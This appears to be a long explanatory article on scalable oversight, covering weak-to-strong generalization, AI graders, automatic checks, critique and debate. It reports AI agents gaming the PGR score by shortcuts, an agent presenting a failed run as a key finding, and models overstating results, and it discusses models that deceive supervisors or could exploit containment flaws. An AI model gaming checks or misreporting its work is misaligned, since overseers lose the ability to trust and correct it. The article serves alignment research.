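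Companies may also stop short of what safety requires. A judge that is right 99% of the time could be good enough for a commercial product, but not for safety if the remaining 1% were the cases in which a model deliberately deceives its supervisors. Profit gives companies a reason to fix the errors that customers notice, which would not include successful deception.

Another commenter thought Krueger had chosen the wrong target. On this view, a model competent enough to be a chief executive is dangerous whether or not anyone gives it the job, because it might have learned to game its training signal or might behave well in training only because it has concealed aims. The commenter argued that this risk comes by far mostly from training ever larger models. Making a model of a given size more useful adds much less risk and may even help, because people facing a dangerous model will want trustworthy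 AI systems that can do complex work. The commenter was especially worried about building smarter models while training them only on signals from the outside world, since a model could learn to manipulate whatever those signals measure. The commenter thought that researchers who want a norm should ask companies to stop building such large models.

One person replied in defence of the post that the two norms can support each other, because both depend on people taking the risk seriously enough to coordinate. They added that the training method also matters, because without reinforcement learning or similar methods, models might not become agents, systems that pursue goals through their own actions, for a long time. Someone else pointed out that a short program could easily turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action, carrying out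 the answer and reporting the result.

The argument that size drives the risk has become weaker since 2023. It assumes that better use of a given model adds little to its competence. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a forum essay from 2026, gives a counterexample. Researchers found that adding the phrase "let's think step by step" to a question improved a model's answers. This looked like a harmless way to get more out of an existing model, but according to the essay it led to the breakthrough of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If methods applied to an existing model can add that much, better verdicts for training might too.

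But Krueger's alternative has the same problem. Krueger wrote that getting AI systems to do simple tasks safely will probably require them to learn from fewer examples, because there isn't enough human labour to supply the feedback. A third commenter replied that learning from fewer examples is itself a capability, and that most safety research closely connected to machine learning advances capability somewhat. The commenter considered this unavoidable and said researchers should plan for it. If that is right, critics of scalable oversight have to show that it advances capability too much for the safety it provides, not just that it advances capability.

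### Differential progress

Researchers call this standard differential progress, which *Safetywashing* defines as technical improvement that disproportionately benefits the safety of AI systems compared with their other properties. Engineers can usually separate work on a program's security from work on its speed, but safety and capability are harder to separate in AI. A more capable system, for example, has fewer accidents but can do more harm when misused. *Safetywashing* therefore rejects the idea that AI becomes safer overall simply because many safety scores rise with capability.

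The definition compares two effects of a piece of research, but a researcher also needs to know what would have happened without that research. Dan H also comments that companies are more likely to release systems that people regard as safe, so even research that improves only safety could bring dangerous systems into use sooner.

*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* discusses a related strategy, in which safety researchers deliberately improve the skills that AI systems need for alignment research, such as philosophical reasoning. It argues that this is a bad bet because the same weaknesses hold AI systems back in both alignment research and AI research in general. They reason poorly about messy concepts and are unreliable when nobody can check their answers against a known truth. Better judges are meant to help with the second weakness. The essay gives RLHF as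 a standard example of alignment work that accidentally improved capabilities.

Speeding up AI progress hurts everyone else who works on safety. People trying to negotiate a pause in AI development, or to build technology that can verify how companies use their computers, need time more than they need better models. If a new training method brings dangerous systems six months closer, all those projects lose six months.

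The essay also argues that people who defend such work tend to hold three beliefs that are hard to reconcile: that the work is tractable, that it overlaps with capabilities research, and that companies have already made all the easy gains in capability. Advocates of scalable oversight face a version of this problem. If judges are about to limit what models can do, and outsiders can easily improve those judges, companies have a strong reason to be improving them already.

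A commenter who builds datasets for improving models at philosophy replied that the side effects are real, but that researchers must weigh them against the benefits, as they would for any other alignment work. The commenter argued that companies already push so hard on general skills that outsiders add little to them, and that gains can also stay narrow. For example, one of the few remaining speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, could teach a model to hold ethical debates in Ainu without making it any better at them in English. The commenter worries more about skills that companies aren't trying to teach but that would help an AI system seize control, such as finding flaws in the schemes meant to contain it.

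The reply offers a better defence of work on the judge than the claim that such work doesn't improve capabilities. In mathematics and programming, developers can generate a huge number of attempts and let a program reward the rare brilliant one. Where no program can check the answer, they can't tell a rare good idea from a confused one, and may end up training the model on noise or teaching it to fool its graders. Methods that don't need a checkable answer should therefore help philosophy more than they help mathematics or AI research. That would be differential progress, provided that developers can still check most AI research results automatically. But the commenter doubts that outsiders should develop general methods of this kind, because many other people will always be exploring them. The commenter also counts making AI graders harder to fool as "ordinary capabilities work", while welcoming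 its benefits for alignment research.

The problem arises in the research plan of Sampura Research, a nonprofit that former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2026 after several years of studying how to combine human and AI verdicts. Coefficient Giving provided an initial $11 million grant. The group plans to spend its first six months building better judges, which it will compare on a public leaderboard, and then to work on getting leading AI companies to use them in training, evaluation and monitoring. Sampura says in its announcement that it aims to help safety more than capabilities, but also that its methods must transfer to datasets that focus on capability.

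A commenter under the announcement wrote that these statements "seem to be in direct opposition". The best way to climb the leaderboard would be to find techniques that improve oversight in general, including oversight of capability, even if most of Sampura's test questions concern alignment. Such techniques would not help safety more than capabilities. Sampura could still believe that advancing both at the same speed does more good than harm, but the commenter called that a subtler claim.

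The two aims are compatible if a method helps much more with one kind of task than with the other. Suppose a new method raises the reward gap from 0.3 to 0.6 on tests of whether a model is deceiving its user, and from 0.5 to 0.6 on science questions. Rad and colleagues derived a rule that training time is inversely proportional to this gap, so training against deception would take about half as many steps as before, and training in science about five-sixths as many. The method would help safety more, but it would also speed up capability training, and a company that trains mostly on science would mostly use it for that. Capability questions are useful for testing judges because they often have undisputed answers, but a leaderboard that averaged the two kinds of task would hide the difference between them. Sampura would have to report them separately to show that its judges help safety more.

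## The case for relying less on human judges

A developer can also rely less on human judges. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from flawed verdicts, and supporters of the method hope it will become more accurate than those verdicts. Developers can also have AI systems give the verdicts, or use automatic checks such as software tests and formal proofs instead. All three approaches save human time, and none requires people to get better at judging.

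### Learning more than the supervisor knows

The hope behind weak-to-strong generalization is that a model has already learned what it needs before anyone judges its answers. A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned something about whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor only has to get the model to use what it has learned. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI made this argument in *Weak-to-strong generalization* in 2023 and tested it with small models as supervisors in place of people.

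They first trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers to a task. The supervisor then labelled new examples, making mistakes along the way, and the researchers trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained the same large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They called this last result the strong ceiling, and they scored the student by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

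PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 90%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that matched its supervisor would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1.

The student can itself become a judge. When the task is to accept or reject answers, half of which are right, a judge's reward gap is twice its accuracy minus one. The supervisor in this example has a gap of 0.2 and the student 0.5. A developer who used the student to judge other models would get a much better training signal, even though the supervisor had not improved. The OpenAI researchers hoped to build superhuman reward models and safety classifiers this way.

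Their experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. The researchers then changed the training to also reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's label. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

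Students did less well on the other tasks. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of the gap when trained by the smallest supervisors, and for any given supervisor, a larger student recovered a smaller share. The third task was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer, as a reward model does in RLHF. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Leike, who worked on the study, says in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this was the task he really cared about. He takes the result as some evidence that RLHF won't scale, though he notes that people differ from small models.

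### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Training rewards the student for agreeing with its supervisor, so the student may learn the supervisor's errors too. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor in the example gets 600 right and 400 wrong. If the student agrees with 530 of the right labels and 180 of the wrong ones, it gets 750 questions right, the 530 plus the 220 where it disagreed with a wrong label. That is well above the supervisor's 600, but the student has still copied 45% of the supervisor's errors. With unlimited data and enough training, it would copy all of them, and the PGR would fall to zero.

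In the OpenAI experiments, when the student was far larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then dropped before it had seen every training example once. Stopping at the peak would have added about 5 percentage points of recovery on the ChatGPT task and 15 on the language tasks, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find it. A theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also warns against training the student too long on weak labels. It traces the main limits on the student to the weak model and the training objective, so a good supervisor still matters.

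More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. But *Weak-to-strong generalization* gives a reason this may not carry over to human supervisors. The students had never learned to imitate small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Such a model may learn to give the rater's answer as easily as the true one, and the two are the same wherever the rater is right.

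The experiments may also have been too easy because the large models had been trained on human writing that covered many of the tasks, including answers at the level the researchers wanted. No such text exists for superhuman knowledge. In one small test without this advantage, AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervised a model that had learned from images without labels. That model still did much better than AlexNet.

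### Progress by 2026

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, reported a much higher recovery on a task similar to the one with the worst result in 2023. Models had to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as agents that proposed and tested their own ideas, reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000. The models they trained were small, with a student of about 4 billion parameters and a supervisor of half a billion.

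One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, works out when the student should overrule its supervisor. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and combines this with the strong model's own opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the strong model puts a 70% chance on answer A being better, while the supervisor, which is right 60% of the time on such examples, picks B. The chance that A is better is then

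(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

so the student should learn that A is probably better, against the label. If the strong model had no opinion and started from 50%, the result would be 0.4 and the supervisor's label would stand.

This dependence on the strong model's opinion mattered when Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, with Anthropic's training systems. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The model's initial preferences between the answers were too weak to correct many labels, and Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would help. The agents' best method did transfer to two new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. Another method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

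The 0.97 is also partly due to feedback that would be unavailable in the situation the experiment represents, where people can't judge the task. The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit as many attempts as they liked and received a PGR for each, and computing a PGR requires the correct answers. The transfer to mathematics is therefore the better evidence, since the researchers allowed no changes there except to the method's settings.

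Leike still sees a role for helping the judge. In his talk, he describes assistance and generalization as methods that developers can combine. People judge what they can, AI assistants extend what people can judge, and generalization takes the model beyond that. Suppose assistance raised the supervisor in the first example from 60% to 70%. If training still recovered half of the gap to 90%, the student would reach 80% instead of 75%. The 2023 results suggest that the recovered share might even rise, because students recovered more of the gap from better supervisors on the language tasks and chess puzzles. Other researchers have started to combine the two approaches, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites a paper called "Debate helps weak-to-strong generalization".

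### AI systems as judges

Developers already train models on verdicts from other models. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, the constitution, and a model does much of the judging. The model writes an answer, criticizes it using a principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. A reward model learns from these choices as it would from people's choices in RLHF. People still do some of the judging, since constitutional AI begins with ordinary RLHF.

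Researchers also use language models as graders, to label data or score other models' answers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that such graders are fast and cheap, and don't get tired or misread the guidelines. The paper proposes a test for when a grader can replace people. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples, and the researcher checks whether the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen person, for instance by coming closer to the majority's view. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed.

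This result is weaker than it sounds, because the study also used four ways of prompting and required only one success per dataset. On the other hand, the models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now old. The more lasting limitation is that the test measures agreement with people, so a grader passes if it shares the annotators' misconceptions and may fail if it corrects them.

AI graders do worse when judging requires expertise. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a study in which language models derived new research ideas from scientists' own recent papers, and 6,749 of those scientists rated the ideas. AI graders, including the strongest models, agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. Letting the graders look up relevant material or telling them to answer as a scientist hardly helped. A fairly small model trained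 on the ratings did up to 27% better than the strongest models, and was about as consistent with the scientists as human peer reviewers are. The scientists were biased too, favouring ideas that resembled their own.

#### Grading one's own work

Model graders also tend to favour their own output. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* calls this self-preference and measures it against the judgments of human annotators. When researchers trained models to get better or worse at recognizing their own text, the models' self-preference changed along with that ability.

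A model that rates its own output above others' is biased only if its output isn't better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) points out that most earlier studies couldn't check this because they used open-ended tasks such as conversation and summarization. Tasks with known answers make the check possible. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), earlier studies had found that models still prefer their own output after accounting for true quality, and that this preference extends to the output of other models in the same family.

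*Self-Attribution Bias* found that models were too easy on their own work when they rated fixes they had written for software bugs. The effect was strongest when the rater really had written the code. *The Quiet Bundling* found no meaningful sign that coding agents gave higher marks to code labeled as their own company's. The researchers attached the names "Claude" and "Codex" to 25 pieces of code at random, so they tested only the effect of the name. If both results hold, a developer gains little by hiding the author's name and more by having a different model rate the code.

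An experiment led by Sayash Kapoor at Princeton shows how much lenient self-grading can matter. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means roughly "Forget it, AI can't do your research yet", reports that an AI system built on Claude Opus 4.8 was given the research questions of two human papers, six days, $3,000 of computing credit and software that simulated peer review. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, but it reviewed its own work too leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored its two papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a small sample, and the researchers may have been harsh on ideas that competed with their own. Still, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that the AI reviewer it used "cannot be trusted in isolation".

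#### Errors that judge and model share

Using a different model as judge doesn't remove mistakes that both models make. Suppose a model gives 300 wrong answers out of 1,000, of which 200 are careless slips and 100 come from a misconception that the judge shares. The judge accepts 80% of the right answers, 10% of the slips and 90% of the answers that come from the misconception. It therefore accepts 110 of the 300 wrong answers, or 37%, and its reward gap is a respectable 0.43 (0.80 minus 0.37).

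Training on these verdicts will mostly remove the slips, because they seldom earn a reward. Once only 20 slips are left, the judge accepts 92 of the remaining 120 wrong answers, or 77%, and the gap has shrunk to 0.03. The judge hasn't changed, but training has removed most of the errors it could detect. The errors it misses remain, and they earn slightly more reward than right answers do. Testing the judge before training would not have revealed this problem.

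Leike is more hopeful about deliberate deception. He argues that if bad behaviour is easier to detect than to produce, a monitor that is about as capable as the agent and uses all of its ability will catch whatever the agent tries. Better ways of getting models to use what they know would then also make them safer, because the same methods improve reward models and monitors. This argument covers only behaviour that the monitor can recognize as bad, so it doesn't apply to mistakes caused by a false belief that the monitor shares with the agent.

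### Automatic checks

When a program checks an answer, the result doesn't depend on who wrote it. Software tests check a program only on the inputs that someone chose, but a proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof. The author writes the proof in a language the checker can read, and the checker accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, however elegant the argument is.

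Reliably rejecting wrong answers is especially valuable when right answers are rare. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 1% of its attempts. In 500 attempts, it will succeed about five times on average. A proof checker accepts only those five. A human judge who accepts just 5% of wrong answers, an excellent rate for a person, also passes about 25 of the 495 failures, so about five in six of the accepted solutions are wrong. With the checker, a developer can generate thousands of attempts, train the model on the successes, and repeat the process with a model that succeeds more often.

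This largely explains why recent progress in mathematics and code has been so fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and that it has helped solve long-standing open problems. Supporters of automatic checks can reasonably say that no improvement in human judges has produced gains like these.

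#### Whether the check asks for the right thing

A checker can establish that an answer meets a specification, the formal statement of what the answer should do, but not that the specification is what people wanted. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that every item in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a model could prove that it does. To rule this program out, the developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Someone has to notice that this requirement is missing, and a large program may have thousands of places for such an omission.

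The agents in Anthropic's experiment found several such gaps. PGR, an automatic check, was supposed to reward better ways of learning from a weak supervisor. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student always choose that answer. On the coding task, where the student had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the programs against tests to get the answers. Another workaround was to group the programs by the model that wrote them and work out which groups contained more errors. The score was accurate each time, but it no longer measured how well the student learned from the supervisor.

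People caught these tricks and disqualified the entries. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to remove shortcuts beforehand, and found that capping submissions helped only when the cap was extreme, such as ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) concludes that automated researchers need both evaluations they can't tamper with and people who inspect their methods as well as their results.

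#### Tasks without a checkable answer

Many tasks have no specification that a program could apply. Leike gives the example of judging whether anyone was harmed during a long series of actions by an AI agent. A developer could find out by letting the agent act, but shouldn't, because the test itself could harm someone.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, and they did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit on the length of other models' output. The limit was too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code had run and the percentage was correct, so only a reader who asked what the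 number meant would have found the mistake.

The same contrast appears in social science. Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist's published ones, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Models can also fail when the goal is measurable. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The article's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A program could measure the gain, but somebody had to compare it with the models' descriptions of it.

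### What people still have to judge

With weak-to-strong generalization, people still have to decide whether a student has learned the right thing from their labels, on questions they can't answer themselves. They can't compute a PGR on those questions because nobody has the correct answers. *Weak-to-strong generalization* suggests looking for signs that don't require correct answers, such as whether the student's verdicts are consistent with one another and whether it disagrees with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong. Consistency is easy to measure, but a model that consistently predicts what raters would say would also pass. Recognizing a justified disagreement requires someone who knows the supervisor was wrong, either an expert or a better-assisted judge.

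With AI judges, people write the principles and check a sample of the verdicts. If they check 300 randomly chosen verdicts and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the judge errs less than about 1% of the time. That is a manageable amount of work, far less than judging everything. But the calculation assumes that the checkers are always right, and a judge that errs on one verdict in 10,000 would usually pass even if those errors were the dangerous ones. Developers can also combine human and AI ratings and use people's time where it matters most, but this still requires the human ratings to add something to the AI ratings.

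When checks are automatic, the human work shifts to writing the specification. Anthropic expects the same shift in alignment research as a whole. If agents can test thousands of ideas, the bottleneck becomes evaluation, which means designing experiments whose results people can trust. The company also warns that the agents' ideas may become so hard to follow that they amount to an "alien science". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) proposes testing in advance how far agents can be trusted with such work. Researchers would give agents the notes and code of finished projects and see how well they continue the work, compared with people. They would also test different training signals on research problems that people solved after the model's training data ends. The known results would serve as an answer key, at least for the kinds of question people have already settled.

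## Do the same techniques serve both aims?

Researchers use critique and debate both to improve a model's answers and to help a judge. A critic that finds a bug in a program can report it to the model, which fixes the bug, or to a person, who rejects the program. Several models can argue to reach a better answer together, or to help a judge find out which of them is right. But a critic or debate that works well for one purpose can be useless for the other.

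### One critic, two uses

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* tested both uses of critique with the same models. The researchers trained language models to summarize one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to detect whether a summary had a flaw, describe the flaw, and rewrite the summary. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the setting was a video game, and the rewritten summary mentioned Minecraft.

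To test the critiques on people, the researchers asked labelers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some labelers also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. These labelers found about 50% more flaws than those without help. When the model had written the summary, they found at least one flaw in 78% of cases, against 54% without help, and they rated these summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, against 5.6 without help.

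Finding more flaws is an improvement only if people haven't also started to accept bogus ones. To check this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and asked the same writers to review the labelers' objections. Labelers found the deliberate flaw 45% of the time with help from the critiques and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the objections valid when labelers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra objections were about as sound as the others. This is good evidence that the critiques helped people notice flaws. It doesn't give a reward gap, because the researchers had no answer key for the summaries and couldn't count how often labelers marked down a good one.

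The researchers also had the models rewrite their own summaries. Small models gained little or nothing from this. The largest models improved their summaries, and critiques helped them improve more if they wrote several and used the best. But writing several critiques takes extra computation. When a model instead wrote several new versions without any critique and kept the best, the results were at least as good, though noisy. The critiques clearly helped people, but the model might have done as well by spending the same computation on more attempts.

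### Flaws a model detects but doesn't explain

A model can improve its output by writing two answers and keeping the one it scores higher, even if it can't explain what is wrong with the other. A person who has to judge an answer needs that explanation.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* compares these abilities on one scale. The model writes two answers to a question. To measure how well it detects flaws, the researchers keep the answer that the model scores as less likely to be flawed. To measure how well it explains flaws, they have a person read the model's critique of each answer and keep the answer with the less serious valid criticism. They then count how often the chosen answer beats one of the two picked at random, with a tie counting as half a win. A perfect choice would score 75%, because it ties when the random pick is the better answer, which happens half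 the time, and wins otherwise.

On summaries, choosing by either the model's own scores or its critiques was better than not choosing, but the scores worked better. The models apparently had information about flaws that their critiques left out, and this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. Scores also worked better on logic puzzles, but critiques worked better on addition and reading comprehension. The researchers suspect this was because a program with the right answers removed invalid critiques, while the scores had no such help.

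Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance that a summary is flawed, but its critique only complains about the wording. The model can use its estimate to discard the summary and write another. A person who reads the critique will find the complaint trivial and accept the summary. Showing the person the 90% doesn't make them a better judge, because they can't check it, and if they follow it, the model is judging for them. The number may also rest on something irrelevant, such as the writing style of a labeler whose summaries usually attract criticism.

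Unexplained flaws in answers also limit what a model can learn from people. If a model can write an excellent answer but can't show people what is wrong with a merely plausible one, people will reward both, and training won't favour the excellent one.

Explaining a flaw can achieve more than detecting it. Suppose no programmer knows about a common security hole. A model trained on programmers' labels will learn to call the affected code safe, but a critic might still describe the hole, and a programmer who reads the description could confirm that it is real.

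### Models that correct themselves

Researchers who study self-correction leave the human reader out. In the purest form of self-correction, a model answers a question, reviews its answer and answers again, with no outside information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this usually made the answers worse. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains, but had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%, so the model could correct some of its mistakes but couldn't tell which answers needed correcting.

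Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the effect of a revision. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) · (share of wrong answers repaired) − a · (share of right answers spoiled)

Suppose a model revises its answers, correcting 40% of the wrong ones but making 5% of the right ones wrong. Its accuracy rises by 13 percentage points if it starts at 60%, but falls by almost 3 if it starts at 95%, because it then has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose. Zhang tested 29 open models, and revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on a reading-comprehension test and in 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 25.5 points in mathematics even though it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones.

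Self-correction works much better when a model can easily check its answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. A second attempt removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Models changed right answers to wrong ones on at most 2.1% of the puzzles, compared with up to 13.25% of harder reasoning and expert-level questions. Gemini 3 Pro went from 97% to 100% on the puzzles but gained little more than a point on a set of difficult reasoning questions. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while they reason. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) supports this idea. The researchers planted errors in models' written reasoning, and the models, including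 some without special training for long reasoning, often corrected the errors as they continued.

These studies measure only the model's answers, not whether a judge can recognize the mistakes that remain.

### Who receives the bug report

A critic can miss real flaws or report flaws that don't exist, and how much each error matters depends on who receives the report. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that OpenAI trained to comment on programmers' code. They value each comment by a formula, where p is the chance that the comment is correct:

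value = p · (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) · (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a critic examines 200 changes to a program, 40 of which contain a bug. On a cautious setting, it reports 20 real bugs and 5 that don't exist. On a sensitive setting, it reports 32 real bugs and 128 that don't exist. Each real bug it reports saves an hour of later work.

If the reports go to a person, each takes ten minutes to check. A false report wastes another 15 minutes on average, because the person sometimes rejects a good program or "fixes" working code, and takes later reports less seriously. If the reports go to the model, it tries a revision and runs the tests, which takes the equivalent of one minute. A false report leads to a needless revision, but the tests catch most of the damage, so it wastes only one more minute.

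| Reports go to | Cautious critic | Sensitive critic |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 875 minutes saved | 1,600 minutes lost |
| The model | 1,170 minutes saved | 1,632 minutes saved |

The sensitive critic is a bad choice for the person but the better choice for the model, as long as the tests are good enough that a false report wastes no more than about five minutes on average. With weaker tests, the cautious critic is better for the model too.

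OpenAI's experience matches the example. Trębacz and colleagues write that automatic checks used in training can be over-sensitive, because they are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible. For the reviewer that programmers see, they chose to miss more bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, since people stop using a tool that wastes their time. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single checker used both to train models and to help programmers may fail at both. For instance, a model trained to satisfy an over-sensitive checker might learn to write overly cautious code that is harder to review.

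A developer doesn't always need two critics, though. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how aggressively their critic, CriticGPT, looked for problems, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*. The right setting depends on what a person's verdict is for. A person who gives verdicts for training can tolerate more false alarms than a programmer with a deadline, because false acceptances do more harm in training than false rejections. But if a critic flags fewer problems, people may take its silence as proof that a program is safe, which is the kind of over-reliance that Trębacz and colleagues consider serious.

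### Debating to reach an answer

Multi-agent debate and judged debate differ more than the two uses of critique do. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of multi-agent debate in which several copies of a model answer the same question separately. Each copy then reads the others' answers and reasoning and gives a new answer. After a few rounds, the copies usually agree.

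In one of the study's problems, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of ChatGPT counted 225 gems, and another counted 595, the correct total. After reading the other solution, the first copy corrected the number of rubies but still got the emeralds wrong, and answered 560. It reached 595 a round later. With three copies and two rounds, debate raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 77% to 85%. A majority vote among three copies that didn't see each other's answers reached 81%.

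The vote used fewer answers than the debate, because the debating copies wrote new answers in every round. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the full set of 1,319 problems, using the same number of answers for both methods. With six answers, voting scored 85.3% and debate 83.2%. With nine, voting scored 88.2% and debate 83.0%. Much of the benefit of debate seemed to come from sampling several answers.

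In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) reached a similar conclusion on seven benchmarks. A single copy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%. With five copies, a vote on the first answers averaged 76.9%, while the best of nine debate set-ups averaged 73.8%, even though it used more computation.

They also proved that, in a simplified model of debate, talking doesn't make the copies more accurate on average. Suppose each copy keeps a tally of the evidence for each answer, with three marks for the right answer and two for a wrong one. It gives each answer in proportion to the marks, so it is right 60% of the time. It then hears an answer from another copy with the same tally and adds a mark for that answer. With probability 0.6 it hears the right answer and its share of right marks rises to 4/6, and with probability 0.4 it falls to 3/6. The average is

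0.6 · 4/6 + 0.4 · 3/6 = 0.6

so the copy is, on average, exactly as likely to be right as before. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

The proof assumes that the copies count each other's answers and ignore the arguments. Some models come close to this, though it would be a strange assumption about people. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, and that reading others' reasoning could lead them to abandon right answers. Du and colleagues had already noticed that their models agreed rather readily, and got better results from instructions that made them less likely to change their answers. Choi and colleagues likewise improved debate by helping to preserve right answers from round to round.

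*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with 23 open models. On four tasks with automatic scoring, a single model averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and a vote over the same number of answers 84.8%. Debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, because each copy had to reread the others' answers. Nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange. Debates between different models did no better, losing to votes among the same models by about one point. Ferreira and colleagues also found that debate can look worse than it is when long debates exceed the amount of text a model can take in. Fixing this technical fault turned a 1.8-point deficit into a tie.

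Debate sometimes beats voting. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o had to infer product attributes that were only implied. With ten calls to the model for each method, debate scored 87.91% and voting 86.69%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight overall advantage for debate over voting, made up of many wins and losses across questions that nearly cancel out. If a developer could predict which questions benefit, debate might be worth using on those.

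Most of these experiments used small or old models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small ones because the best models already answer nearly all the questions on such tests correctly. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether today's strongest models could gain from debating harder problems.

### Debating to inform a judge

Judged debate has a different purpose, and researchers have to test it differently.

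| | Multi-agent debate | Judged debate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Several models, often copies of one model | Two debaters and a judge, usually weaker |
| Incentives | Find a good answer and agree on it | Win the judge's verdict |
| Measure of success | Accuracy of the joint answer | Accuracy of the judge's verdict |
| Main baseline | A majority vote over equally many answers | The judge alone, or with a single consultant |

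A vote among copies of a model can't replace judged debate, because the copies may share a misconception. If five copies of a strong model all give the same wrong answer, the vote is unanimous, and a judge who sees the result has no reason to doubt it. In judged debate, one side is rewarded for showing the judge what is wrong with the other's answer. This gives the judge an argument to check, though it helps only if the debater can find the mistake and the judge can follow the explanation.

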